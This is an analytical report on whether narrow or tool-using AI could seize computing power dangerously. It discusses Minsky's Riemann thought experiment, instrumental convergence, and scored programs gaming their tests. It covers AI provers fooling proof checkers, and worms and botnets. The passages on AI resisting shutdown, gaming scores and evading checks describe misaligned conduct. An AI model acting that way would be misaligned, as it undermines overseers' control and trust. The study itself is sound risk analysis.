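# Could a narrow, non-agentic AI gain enough computing power to threaten humanity? A comparison with chatbots that have tools

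## The question, the terms and what a system would need

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one kind of task, such as playing chess, ranking web pages or proving theorems. Such a program can far outperform people at its task while representing nothing outside it. The best-known arguments that AI might endanger humanity concern a different sort of system, one that models the wider world and makes plans in it. An old worry takes in the narrow kind too. Almost any computation goes better with more computers, so a program with a harmless task might end up taking the machines and the electricity that people depend on. (In the standard thought experiment, the task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis.)

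Could that happen? And how does the danger compare with that from a capable chatbot that has tools? Two examples make the comparison definite.

One is a theorem prover that other software calls as a subroutine. The calling program passes it a mathematical statement and a time limit. The prover tries sequences of logical steps, returns a proof or reports that it found none, and stops. Its data structures hold formulas and rules of inference, and nothing in them represents the computer it runs on or the people who own that computer.

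The other is a chatbot that can run code, browse the web and hold credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that software uses to log in to accounts. Suppose one of the accounts is with a company that rents out computers by the hour. Given the same theorem, the chatbot can attempt a proof itself, install a prover, or rent forty machines and run the prover on all of them.

More computing power would help both systems. But the chatbot can write "rent a machine" and the software around it will carry out the instruction, whereas the prover can output only a proof or a report of failure. The answer to this report's question depends largely on how firm that difference is and whether there is any way around it.

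### Narrow is not the same as non-agentic

Discussions of "narrow, non-agentic AI" tend to treat two properties as one. Narrowness concerns the range of tasks a system performs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose AI as a system that can perform a variety of tasks. The AI researcher Richard Ngo focuses instead on what a system needs internally. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he argues that memorised heuristics can be enough in a narrow domain, but that a system needs more than what it has memorised when tasks run for weeks, environments vary or data are scarce. Narrow systems can still be very capable. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that several "grand challenges"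 in AI, including chess, were solved by systems far less general than people had expected.

Agency concerns what happens to a system's output. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sets out seven quite different definitions of an agent from computer science. The loosest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, includes anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Read literally, that includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without the behaviour having been specified in advance.

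For a question about acquiring computers, a middle course works best. An agent chooses actions towards a goal, observes the results and chooses again. A non-agentic system maps an input to an output, does not act on the result and pursues nothing between uses. All four combinations exist:

| | Non-agentic | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A chess engine that analyses one position | A controller that steers robots round a warehouse |
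| General | A language model that answers one question | A coding agent that edits, runs and repairs a program |

Whether a chess engine is an agent is open to dispute. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define agency by behaviour alone, and they count a chess program as an agent because it reliably heads for checkmate whatever the opponent does. This is plausible for an engine that plays a whole game, since it observes each reply and chooses again, but less so for one that analyses a single position for a human player, returns a move and stops. Whether or not it is an agent, a chess engine controls only moves on the board, which give it no way to obtain a second computer.

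The warehouse controller shows that narrow systems can act with very little supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score several systems from 0 to 5 on different properties. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy but only 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot model with tools, gets 3 for each. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, also gets 3 for autonomy, but 1 for generality and 1 for efficacy, the power to affect an environment. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, but their ordering is hard to dispute.

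The prover and the chatbot differ in both breadth and agency. If one turns out to be more dangerous, comparing these two alone cannot show whether breadth or agency is responsible.

### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, it produces a likely continuation. Further training makes it good at answering questions and following instructions, but its output is still text. A fairly small amount of ordinary software turns it into an agent.

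That software begins by giving the model a prompt, which describes the task and lists the available tools, with a format for requesting each one. The model's continuation may contain a request in that format, known as a tool call. The software recognises the request, carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is the agent loop. It goes round until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps or cost. For a trivial job, recording the name of the largest file in a folder, it might go like this:

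1. The software gives the model the task and two tools, one that lists a folder and one that writes a file.
2. The model outputs a request to list the folder "reports".
3. The software lists it and adds the result to the text: budget 4 MB, survey 9 MB, minutes 1 MB.
4. The model outputs a request to write "survey" into a note in the same folder.
5. The software tries this and adds an error message: the folder is read-only.
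6. The model outputs a request to save the note in the user's home folder; the software does so, and the model reports that the job is done.

The model only continued a text, but the system as a whole worked around an obstacle because the error message had become part of that text. Nobody would mind in this case, but the error message looks the same whether a folder is read-only by accident or on purpose. People would be more likely to object if the system had worked around a spending limit.

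A system can have memory without any new principle. The growing text serves as memory during a task, and the software can save notes in a file and paste them into the prompt for a later task. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

A system's agency therefore can't be determined from its model alone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three layers: a model generates outputs, an agent adds a mechanism that selects and executes actions, and a deployed service adds infrastructure, permissions and people responsible for it. They argue that assessments should often cover the complete system, including its memory, tools and credentials. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise hold that adding tools or memory to a model can change its profile. Their scores illustrate this only loosely. They give plain ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for both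 autonomy and efficacy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 for both, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also the stronger model, so the tools don't explain the whole gap.

### Compute and its units

Compute means computing power, and people measure it in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the total number of arithmetic operations a job takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The other is a rate, in operations per second. The number of AI chips is a rough substitute for this rate.

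The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^26 / 10^15 = 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, for such a run. Ten thousand of these chips would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, if they were never idle.

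A program can therefore get more compute by running on more machines or by running for longer on those it already has. Owners are less likely to notice the second. How much compute would amount to a threat is a separate, harder question.

### Five requirements

Suppose that a system did come to threaten humanity by gathering compute. Five things would have to be true of it.

1. There is a *gain*: more compute would improve the system's score at whatever it does. Otherwise nothing in its training or its search favours getting more, unless a person has simply instructed it to spread.
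2. Ways to get compute are among the *options* it considers. However thorough a search is, it cannot select an output that lies outside the set it searches.
3. The outputs have a *channel* through which they take effect, since a plan to rent ten thousand machines rents none until software or a person carries it out.
4. The system shows *persistence*, continuing through failure and countermeasures. Owners see bills and slow machines, and they switch things off, so one success would not last long.
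5. *Conversion* is possible, meaning that something can turn the compute into large-scale harm. A million computers that do nothing but prove theorems are a huge waste, but they threaten humanity only if they take resources that people need to live or gain some hold over weapons or infrastructure.

The third requirement depends partly on integration, meaning the connections through which a system's output changes the world without a person deciding each time. Output can also change the world through people, which is why the safety of a system that only answers questions is disputed.

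None of the five requires consciousness, hostility or a wish to survive, and each can have a simple cause. Persistence might come from sophisticated planning, an agent loop, or a line of code that makes the program retry. This is one reason to avoid the word "autonomy" here. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of how scholars define agentic AI, repeats Russell and Norvig's view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. A program could lack autonomy in that sense and still be very hard to remove.

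The prover plainly has the gain but seems to lack the options. The chatbot has the gain, the options and a channel because of how it is built, so the requirements it may not meet are persistence and conversion.

Gathering compute is only one way for AI to do large-scale harm, and probably not the most direct. If a malicious expert uses a biological model to design a pathogen, the model needs no extra compute. The expert supplies the aim and the persistence, so only channel and conversion still matter. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* puts new bioweapons and large-scale cyberattacks in this class, but says that loss of control does depend on general intelligence. The channel can be decisive in such cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial program that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions, and the two could be equally good at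 finance.

### Whether the danger needs an agent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues in detail that the main danger lies with agents. His argument has six premises and ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070. He first put the probability of that outcome at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents fairly accurately what gaining power would bring about.

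Carlsmith illustrates strategic awareness with questions that a strategically aware system could answer about as well as people can, such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power". On his account, AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. The prover would lack strategic awareness for the same reason.

Carlsmith allows that systems of this kind could do harm, but he argues that the power they already have limits that harm, and that they will not try to keep that power when people intervene. It is then hard to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it became existential.

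Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* covers the risks that remain when agents are set aside, which mostly come from human conduct. Narrow AI might help a small elite hold power indefinitely, make war between great powers more likely, or make misuse easier. Ngo adds the possible mistreatment of AIs that deserve moral concern. He does not list a program that gathers computers for itself. He does consider the failure of a single AI system that runs the electrical grid or the internet, but he expects normal precautions to deal with it. He calls the whole exercise very speculative.

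In the discussion beneath the essay, Ngo suggests that Facebook's news feed steers the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation, without being an agent. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replies that it does so roughly as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He argues that polarisation is a by-product of the feed, so improving the feed need not make it better at polarising people, whereas a system that selects actions for their long-term consequences gets better at bringing those about as it improves. The matching question for the prover is whether improving it would make it better at obtaining computers or only at finding proofs.

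Christiano also grants that non-agentic reasoning is not a concern if one classes all machinery that steers the future as agentic. That is true, but only by definition, because any narrow program that took over computers would count as agentic once it succeeded. Checking gain, options, channel, persistence and conversion separately avoids this problem, because each is a fact about a particular system, whether or not one calls the system agentic.

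Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, shift the emphasis from the system to its surroundings. They express what an autonomous system could bring about as Π = g(C, A, X, P, S), where the letters stand for capability, autonomy, external access, persistence and strategic competence. They do not specify the function g or a scale for Π, so the formula can help organise an inquiry but cannot produce a number. They also do not think that every factor must be high, because one brief action can have lasting consequences and a narrow capability can matter a great deal if it works through a powerful interface.

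This somewhat weakens Carlsmith's reassurance about systems that do not seek power. If the harm such a system can do is limited by the power it already has, then the limit depends on how much power its owners have given it, and owners sometimes put programs of quite modest ability in charge of critical operations.

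## The theorem prover that turns the Earth into computers

The thought experiment is commonly attributed to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. Someone builds a machine and asks it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The problem is extremely hard, and the machine works out that more computing power would improve its chances. It therefore converts all the matter it can get into computers, which kills the people who wanted the proof, even though nobody gave it a harmful goal.

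Minsky does not seem to have published the story himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discussed a version of it in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook credits Minsky with having "once suggested" it, and in that version the machine takes over the Earth's resources. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry in LessWrong's community wiki, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, and in its version the machine consumes the solar system. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the machine in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) does the same. Bostrom calls the result "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

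As an argument, the story needs four premises:

1. More compute raises the chance of finding a proof.
2. The machine selects whatever raises that chance.
3. Obtaining compute is among the things it can select.
4. Nothing stops it.

The claim about compute is broadly right, though it depends on how the machine uses the compute. The hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros, and a computer can check them in order. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, describes a project that verified the hypothesis up to a height of 10^8 in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The build took more than 240,000 CPU hours on a supercomputer called Cirrus, or about 27 years on one processor. A solar system full of computers doing the same thing would still leave infinitely many zeros unchecked. It might find a counterexample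 if the hypothesis were false, but a proof has to come from a search for arguments, which more compute does help with.

The story assumes that the machine selects whatever raises its chances of success, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. Most software stops when it has an answer or reaches a limit. The story requires a machine without a limit, and even success might not stop such a machine, since it could always use more computers to check its proof again. Bostrom makes this point about goals that look easy to complete. A rule such as "stop once three independent checkers accept the proof" would remove most of the reason to continue.

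The story assumes that nothing stops the machine. To turn rock into processors, and to keep doing it while governments object, the machine would have to be good at mining, chip-making, logistics and probably war. It is therefore not a narrow system, even though its goal is narrow. Whether the story applies to narrow systems depends on the remaining premise, that obtaining compute is one of the actions the machine can select.

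### Candidate proofs and actions in the world

That premise can be put formally. Write Y for the set of candidate proofs, meaning all sequences of inference steps up to some length. Let s(y) be the score of a candidate y, which is 1 if y is a valid proof of the theorem and 0 if it is not. A prover looks for

y* = argmax s(y), over all y in Y,

which just means a candidate with the highest score. Compute determines how many members of Y the prover gets through before its time runs out. If P(c) is its chance of success with compute c, then P rises as c rises, so the gain is real. But the prover does not choose c. It chooses y, and whatever it returns is a sequence of inference steps. A prover a billion times faster returns a sequence of inference steps sooner.

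The machine in the story solves a different problem. It has a set A of actions in the world and some estimate c(a) of the compute it would have after taking action a. It looks for

a* = argmax P(c(a)), over all a in A.

If A contains "take over a data centre", and the machine predicts that this would work, that action beats continuing to use the computers it has.

Suppose a theorem has exactly one proof of twelve steps, with ten possible inferences at each step, so there are 10^12 possible sequences. A machine that tests a million sequences a second, in random order and without repeats, gets through 8.64 × 10^10 in a day and has an 8.6% chance of finding the proof. Ten machines would have an 86% chance, but the prover has no way to get the other nine. Now add a second program that chooses between running the prover on one machine and renting nine more to run it on all ten. It compares the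 two chances of success and picks the higher one, so it acquires computers. This program is far cruder than the prover, since it compares only two numbers while the prover works through 86 billion sequences. Whether a program acquires computers depends much more on which options it can choose from than on how powerful its search is.

The same goes for a chess engine, where a deeper search only changes which of about thirty legal moves it picks. Strong engines do choose how long to search for each move, and searching longer is one way of getting more compute, but their programmers gave them that option on purpose and the chess clock limits it.

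A prover can also end up with more computers without selecting anything. Companies that rent out machines offer autoscaling, software that adds machines when the existing ones are busy. A prover given a theorem it cannot prove and no time limit keeps every machine busy. If it is written to spread over whatever machines are available, and nobody has set an upper limit, the autoscaler will keep adding machines until the money or the supply of machines runs out. A narrow program can gain a large amount of compute this way, but the growth ends when a person closes the account, because neither the prover nor the autoscaler can open another.

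### Instrumental convergence

A machine that chooses among actions could have reason to seek computing power even if its goal had nothing to do with mathematics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that unless its designers take special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources, since all of these would help it win more games. Unlike a chess engine that analyses positions, his robot models the world and plans in it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, including self-preservation, keeping their goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

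Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021) proved part of this as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The theorem is about Markov decision processes with a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. The power of a state is, roughly, how much reward an optimal policy could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A state has high power if many other states can be reached from it.

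In a simple example, a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then pick one of three other final states. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to a state that the machine can reach only by staying on. So if only the final state matters, an optimal policy avoids the off switch in three quarters of the cases. With 99 final states reachable by staying on instead of three, it would avoid the switch in 99 cases out of 100. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, where the environment has this kind of symmetry, at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function make the choice that keeps more outcomes open at least as good as the other.

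The theorem assumes optimal behaviour in a finite environment that the policy fully takes into account, and it counts reward functions as though designers picked among the rearrangements blindly. Real designers do not pick blindly, and trained systems are not optimal. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the requirement of optimality, but its results still concern only the states in the decision problem. For a prover whose states are unfinished proofs, a high-power state is one from which many lines of proof remain open. The theorem therefore gives some reason to expect a good prover to avoid dead ends, but no reason to expect it to avoid an off switch, which is not among its states.

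The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the thesis supports as much as Bostrom wants it to, even for agents. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) he separates the claim that certain means would be useful for many goals from the claim that a superintelligent agent would in fact pursue them. He considers an agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices rationality makes more likely. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and he thinks these three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

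This is somewhat reassuring about agents whose goals nobody knows, but less so about an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because its goal is known and more computing power would plainly serve it. It is unclear whether seizing computers would be the best way to get them. The agent could also raise P by asking for more machines, renting them or waiting for cheaper ones, and people would be less likely to switch it off for doing so. An agent that estimated the risks well might do all three before it tried anything hostile, but that depends on its circumstances and would be a poor safeguard.

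### Leaks

The formal argument about Y also has a weakness. It assumes that testing a candidate only produces a score, but testing is a physical process on a real machine and can have side effects, which searches have found before.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases from researchers who use evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates in a population, varies them and repeats. In one experiment, the search was meant to repair faulty programs. The researchers stored the correct output in files and scored each program by how closely its output matched. After several generations, many programs that were still clearly broken got perfect scores at once. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring software gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. In a student competition at the University of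 Texas, programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One evolved player learned to make moves extremely far away, and it won by default because its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to represent the enlarged board.

Bird and Layzell (2002) describe a leak through hardware in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. They used an evolutionary search to connect transistors through programmable switches and rewarded circuits whose output oscillated. One circuit scored well by acting as a radio receiver. It used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation.

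Each of these searches stayed within its set of candidates. The radio was one of the possible arrangements of switches, and the distant move was legal. The researchers had misjudged what some candidates would do when tested. So the conclusion about provers needs a qualification. However strong the search is, it cannot acquire a computer unless testing one of its candidates would have that effect.

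Even then, acquiring the computer would have to raise the candidate's score, or the search would discard it. The leaks in these anecdotes raised the score immediately. For example, one program deleted some files and got a perfect mark in the same test. Renting a machine takes an account, a means of payment and an exact instruction, and an instruction that is only mostly correct does not raise the score. If the instruction is 40 characters long and there are 64 possible characters, blind search has to find one string among 64^40, or about 10^72. A prover that only combines inference rules from a fixed list cannot generate that string at all. Even if a search did rent a machine, the machine would sit idle unless something also moved the search onto it.

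A language model that has read many examples of such instructions can often write a working one on the first attempt. A prover that contains a language model, as the strongest provers now do, may therefore easily exploit a leak that is useless to an evolutionary search.

### The provers that exist

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, is about as close as any powerful modern system comes to the prover in the comparison. It learned to write proofs in Lean through reinforcement learning. A neural network proposes tactics, which are commands that break a mathematical goal into simpler ones, Lean returns what is left to prove, and the network tries again from there. By the definitions used here, it is a narrow agent, since it observes results and chooses again. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, some only after days of computing, partly by generating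 variants of a problem and training on those first. It could therefore have used a lot more compute, but it could only choose tactics, and its engineers decided how many chips it ran on.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used a different kind of system to prove the Riemann hypothesis: Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. He released the proof on 20 November 2026. A post by the mathematician Terence Tao from the same day, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes an internal AI model and an "enormous" proof of a more general statement that existed only in Lean. The proof was 17 million lines long. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

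Alpöge and Claude shared the work, according to Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he steered the two of them to the right setting and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. The machine that finally did what Minsky's machine was supposed to do therefore belongs with the chatbots in this comparison, and it can discuss data centres as readily as number theory.

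Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the proof took (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026), and there is no public record of who allotted it. Since the model was internal, it presumably ran on machines that Anthropic owns or rents, in amounts that staff approved. The computing power needed to check the proof is better documented, but it is a poor guide to how much was needed to find it. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independent checker got through the complete proof in under 28 minutes. Whatever the total was, one company could supply it, so for this theorem P(c) approached 1 with far less computing power than a solar system turned into computers would provide, though other theorems are harder. The people checking the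 proof also had a stopping rule. After dozens of them had recompiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result, the communities declared full confidence.

A Lean file is a program as well as a piece of mathematics, and compiling it can run instructions it contains. A prover that writes Lean therefore produces text that may act on the computer that receives it, a kind of leak that the formal argument leaves out. The Lean and Mathlib communities took this risk into account by running their final checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source could not affect the checks. But someone has to compile the source to make the export, and dozens of people compiled 17 million lines that none of them could have read. There is no sign that the files contained anything harmful. A prover restricted to a fixed list of safe tactics would avoid this risk.

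A prover might also cheat by fooling the checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem, that got past both Lean and a second checker by exploiting a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that as AI systems wrote longer proofs, some people began to worry that they would look for such bugs as a shortcut. He had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly asked. His own checker, one of those that accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false one. Even if a prover fooled a checker, it would only get a false theorem accepted, and would need a further leak to obtain a computer.

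An earlier attempt is closer to the original story because the model failed. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not prove it but improved a related bound. It then offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This is a single episode that the developer chose to publish, so it cannot show how such systems behave in general. It does show that a system can fail at this task, with more compute as an obvious remedy, and respond by offering its partial result.

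Yudkowsky reacted to the November proof with alarm, but for a different reason from the one in the story. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky calls the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test, including improving AI, and compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams takes this seriously but suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

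Persistence, at least, has already appeared in AI systems that do mathematics. In another project that began in August, a team of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says the agents ran largely autonomously for eleven days and checked one another's statements, while humans supplied a one-line statement of the theorem, some comments on priorities and a little encouragement. No one was trying to stop the agents, so the run did not test whether they would persist against countermeasures.

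## Worms and botnets: simple programs that took over computers

Programs with no model of the world have taken over thousands of computers, sometimes millions, and kept control while people tried to get the computers back. They could do this because a person had found a way into other computers and written it into the program. Most of these programs are worms. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs independently and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A botnet is a group of infected machines that take orders from a remote operator.

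The researchers who built the first worms wanted computing power and had permission to take it. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than a hundred networked computers often stood idle at night. Each worm consisted of several segments running on different machines. To grow, a segment tried network addresses in order until it found an idle computer, then sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the worm. If one segment stopped responding, the others added a replacement. A worm could run almost any computation, and one produced real-time animation.

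One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. They suspected that one copy of the worm had become corrupted. Each machine that loaded the faulty copy crashed, which left the worm a segment short, so it recruited another machine and crashed that too. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, but the researchers had built in a message that made every segment halt, and it worked. By then, a rule for replacing lost segments and a single fault had been enough to crash about 100 machines.

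### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the judgment in his criminal appeal, he wanted to demonstrate how weak the network's security was. The Los Angeles Times' *Student Tells How ‘Worm’ Went Wild* (1990) reports that he gave a slightly different purpose at his trial, testifying that he wanted to see whether he could write a program that would spread as widely as possible; he had no other use for the computers.

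The worm could enter a computer in four ways. It exploited errors in two common network programs, one that delivered mail and one that looked up users. It also guessed passwords, and it made use of the fact that some computers admitted users of other computers without asking for a password. On each new machine it collected the addresses of further machines from ordinary system files. It marked some of these addresses as already infected or immune, and it held little other information about the world.

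Morris wanted only one copy of the worm on each machine, since several would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. He made the worm check for an existing copy before it installed another. But a programmer could have protected a computer by making it falsely report that it already had a copy, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He expected this to do little harm, because restarting a computer removed the worm and most computers were restarted every week or two.

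Morris had badly underestimated how often his worm would check whether a machine was already infected. According to Spafford's chronology, the University of Pennsylvania, whose machines happened to be immune, logged 210 attempted infections in twelve hours. On an infected machine, 210 attempts at one in seven would have added about 30 copies. Spafford describes the rule a little differently, with one copy in seven never checking for others, and he found two more faults. A copy that was due to quit did a good deal of password guessing first, and the check could fail on a busy machine, so overloading made further overloading more likely. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine (roughly the number of programs waiting for the processor) reached 100, when below 10 would have been normal.

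The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traces this number to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied the same percentage to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers, though MIT may not have been typical. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, and Spafford's figure of less than 5% implies fewer than 3,000.

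People used the network the worm was clogging to help stop it. Researchers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures within twelve hours, a group at Purdue found a simple way that evening to block infection, and others analyzed the program. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but kept them from receiving the fixes. Most sites were clean within two days, although stray copies were still attacking machines in early December.

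Morris could do very little to stop his worm, which, unlike the Xerox worms, had no stop signal. He and a friend at Harvard arranged an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so congested that the message took more than a day to get through. He considered releasing a second worm to find and kill the first, but decided against it.

The worm destroyed no files, and most of the cost was lost computer time and staff time. A more harmful worm would not have needed to be any more intelligent. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased files or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks.

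### Conficker and Mirai

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a few weeks earlier. One security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

Conficker's author also needed a way to send it instructions. Earlier botnets contacted a few dozen fixed internet domains, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker used a formula to generate 250 new domain names every day and tried to contect them, so the author could regain control by registering just one. Companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the domains first. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 names a day, under the national domains of more than a hundred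 countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare, but it largely succeeded in registering or blocking these too.

This left a huge botnet that its author could not direct. In 2010 millions of computers were still infected and spreading the worm, and the author's purpose was still unclear. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders saw keeping the author from controlling the botnet as their biggest success, and not cleaning the infected machines as their biggest failure. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after Microsoft issued the patch. Conficker was extremely hard to remove, even though it had almost no autonomy by Russell and Norvig's standard, since it relied entirely on its author's knowledge.

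Nobody knows exactly how many computers Conficker infected. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* gives the Conficker Working Group's count of 4.6 million, but the group was counting internet addresses. One home computer can appear under several addresses, and a whole company can share one. eWEEK's *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* reports that some security vendors had estimated as many as 9 million infections, while the security company Kaspersky Lab saw only 200,652 addresses in a day on the network that infected machines used to pass updates to one another. These counts measured different things, and Kaspersky still put the total in the millions. *Conficker Summary Review* (2010), from ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, also found that estimates varied widely but all ran into the millions.

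Better figures exist for Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016. It infected cheap devices such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers, mostly by trying a list of 62 common or factory-set logins. Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai probed addresses at random, so it sometimes reached the monitored ones, and a quirk in its code made its probes easy to recognise. Over seven months the probes came from 55.4 million addresses. One device could appear under several addresses because providers keep reassigning them, so the researchers instead estimated how many devices were active at the start of each hour. They found about 65,000 after the first 20 hours, then 200,000 to 300,000 for much of the autumn, a brief peak of 600,000 in late November and about 100,000 by the end of February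 2017.

Mirai's operators used these devices to flood websites and internet companies with more traffic than they could handle. One attack, on a security journalist's website, exceeded 600 gigabits per second. The devices were among the least powerful on the internet, but each had a connection, and flooding a website takes very little computation. Later botnets have done the same on a larger scale. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare estimated that one of them, Aisuru, had one to four million devices.

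### When the computing power is the loot

Mirai's operators cared much less about the devices' processors than about their internet connections. Malware that mines cryptocurrency is a closer match to the theorem prover in the thought experiment, because its operators want the computation itself. To mine, a computer combines a block of transactions with a number, puts the result through a scrambling function and checks whether the output falls below a threshold. If it doesn't, the computer tries another number. The first miner to succeed earns newly issued coins. Each try is independent, so doubling the number of computers doubles the average earnings, as long as they remain a small part of the whole network. Electricity is a large part of the cost of honest mining, but when the mining runs on hijacked computers, their owners pay for it.

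In January 2018 the security company Proofpoint described Smominru, a botnet that had infected more than 526,000 Windows computers. It was using them to mine Monero, a currency designed so that ordinary processors can mine it competitively. The botnet mined about $8,500 worth a day, or 1.6 cents per computer. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) associated more than 4% of all the Monero in circulation with illicit mining.

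A program of this kind has two parts. One searches for numbers with a certain mathematical property, an extremely narrow task, and the other spreads the search to more computers. Replacing the search for numbers with a search for proofs would produce a crude version of Minsky's machine, though it would seize computers for a different reason. Minsky's machine takes them because it has worked out that they would help, whereas the spreading part of a mining program copies itself because its author programmed it to. It would do so even if the mining earned nothing, because only the person who combined the two parts planned to use more computers to get more coins.

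### Damage from taking computers away

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017 through a hijacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a company's network, it copied itself from machine to machine, scrambled the disks and demanded a ransom. Paying was useless because the attackers could not restore the data. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military.

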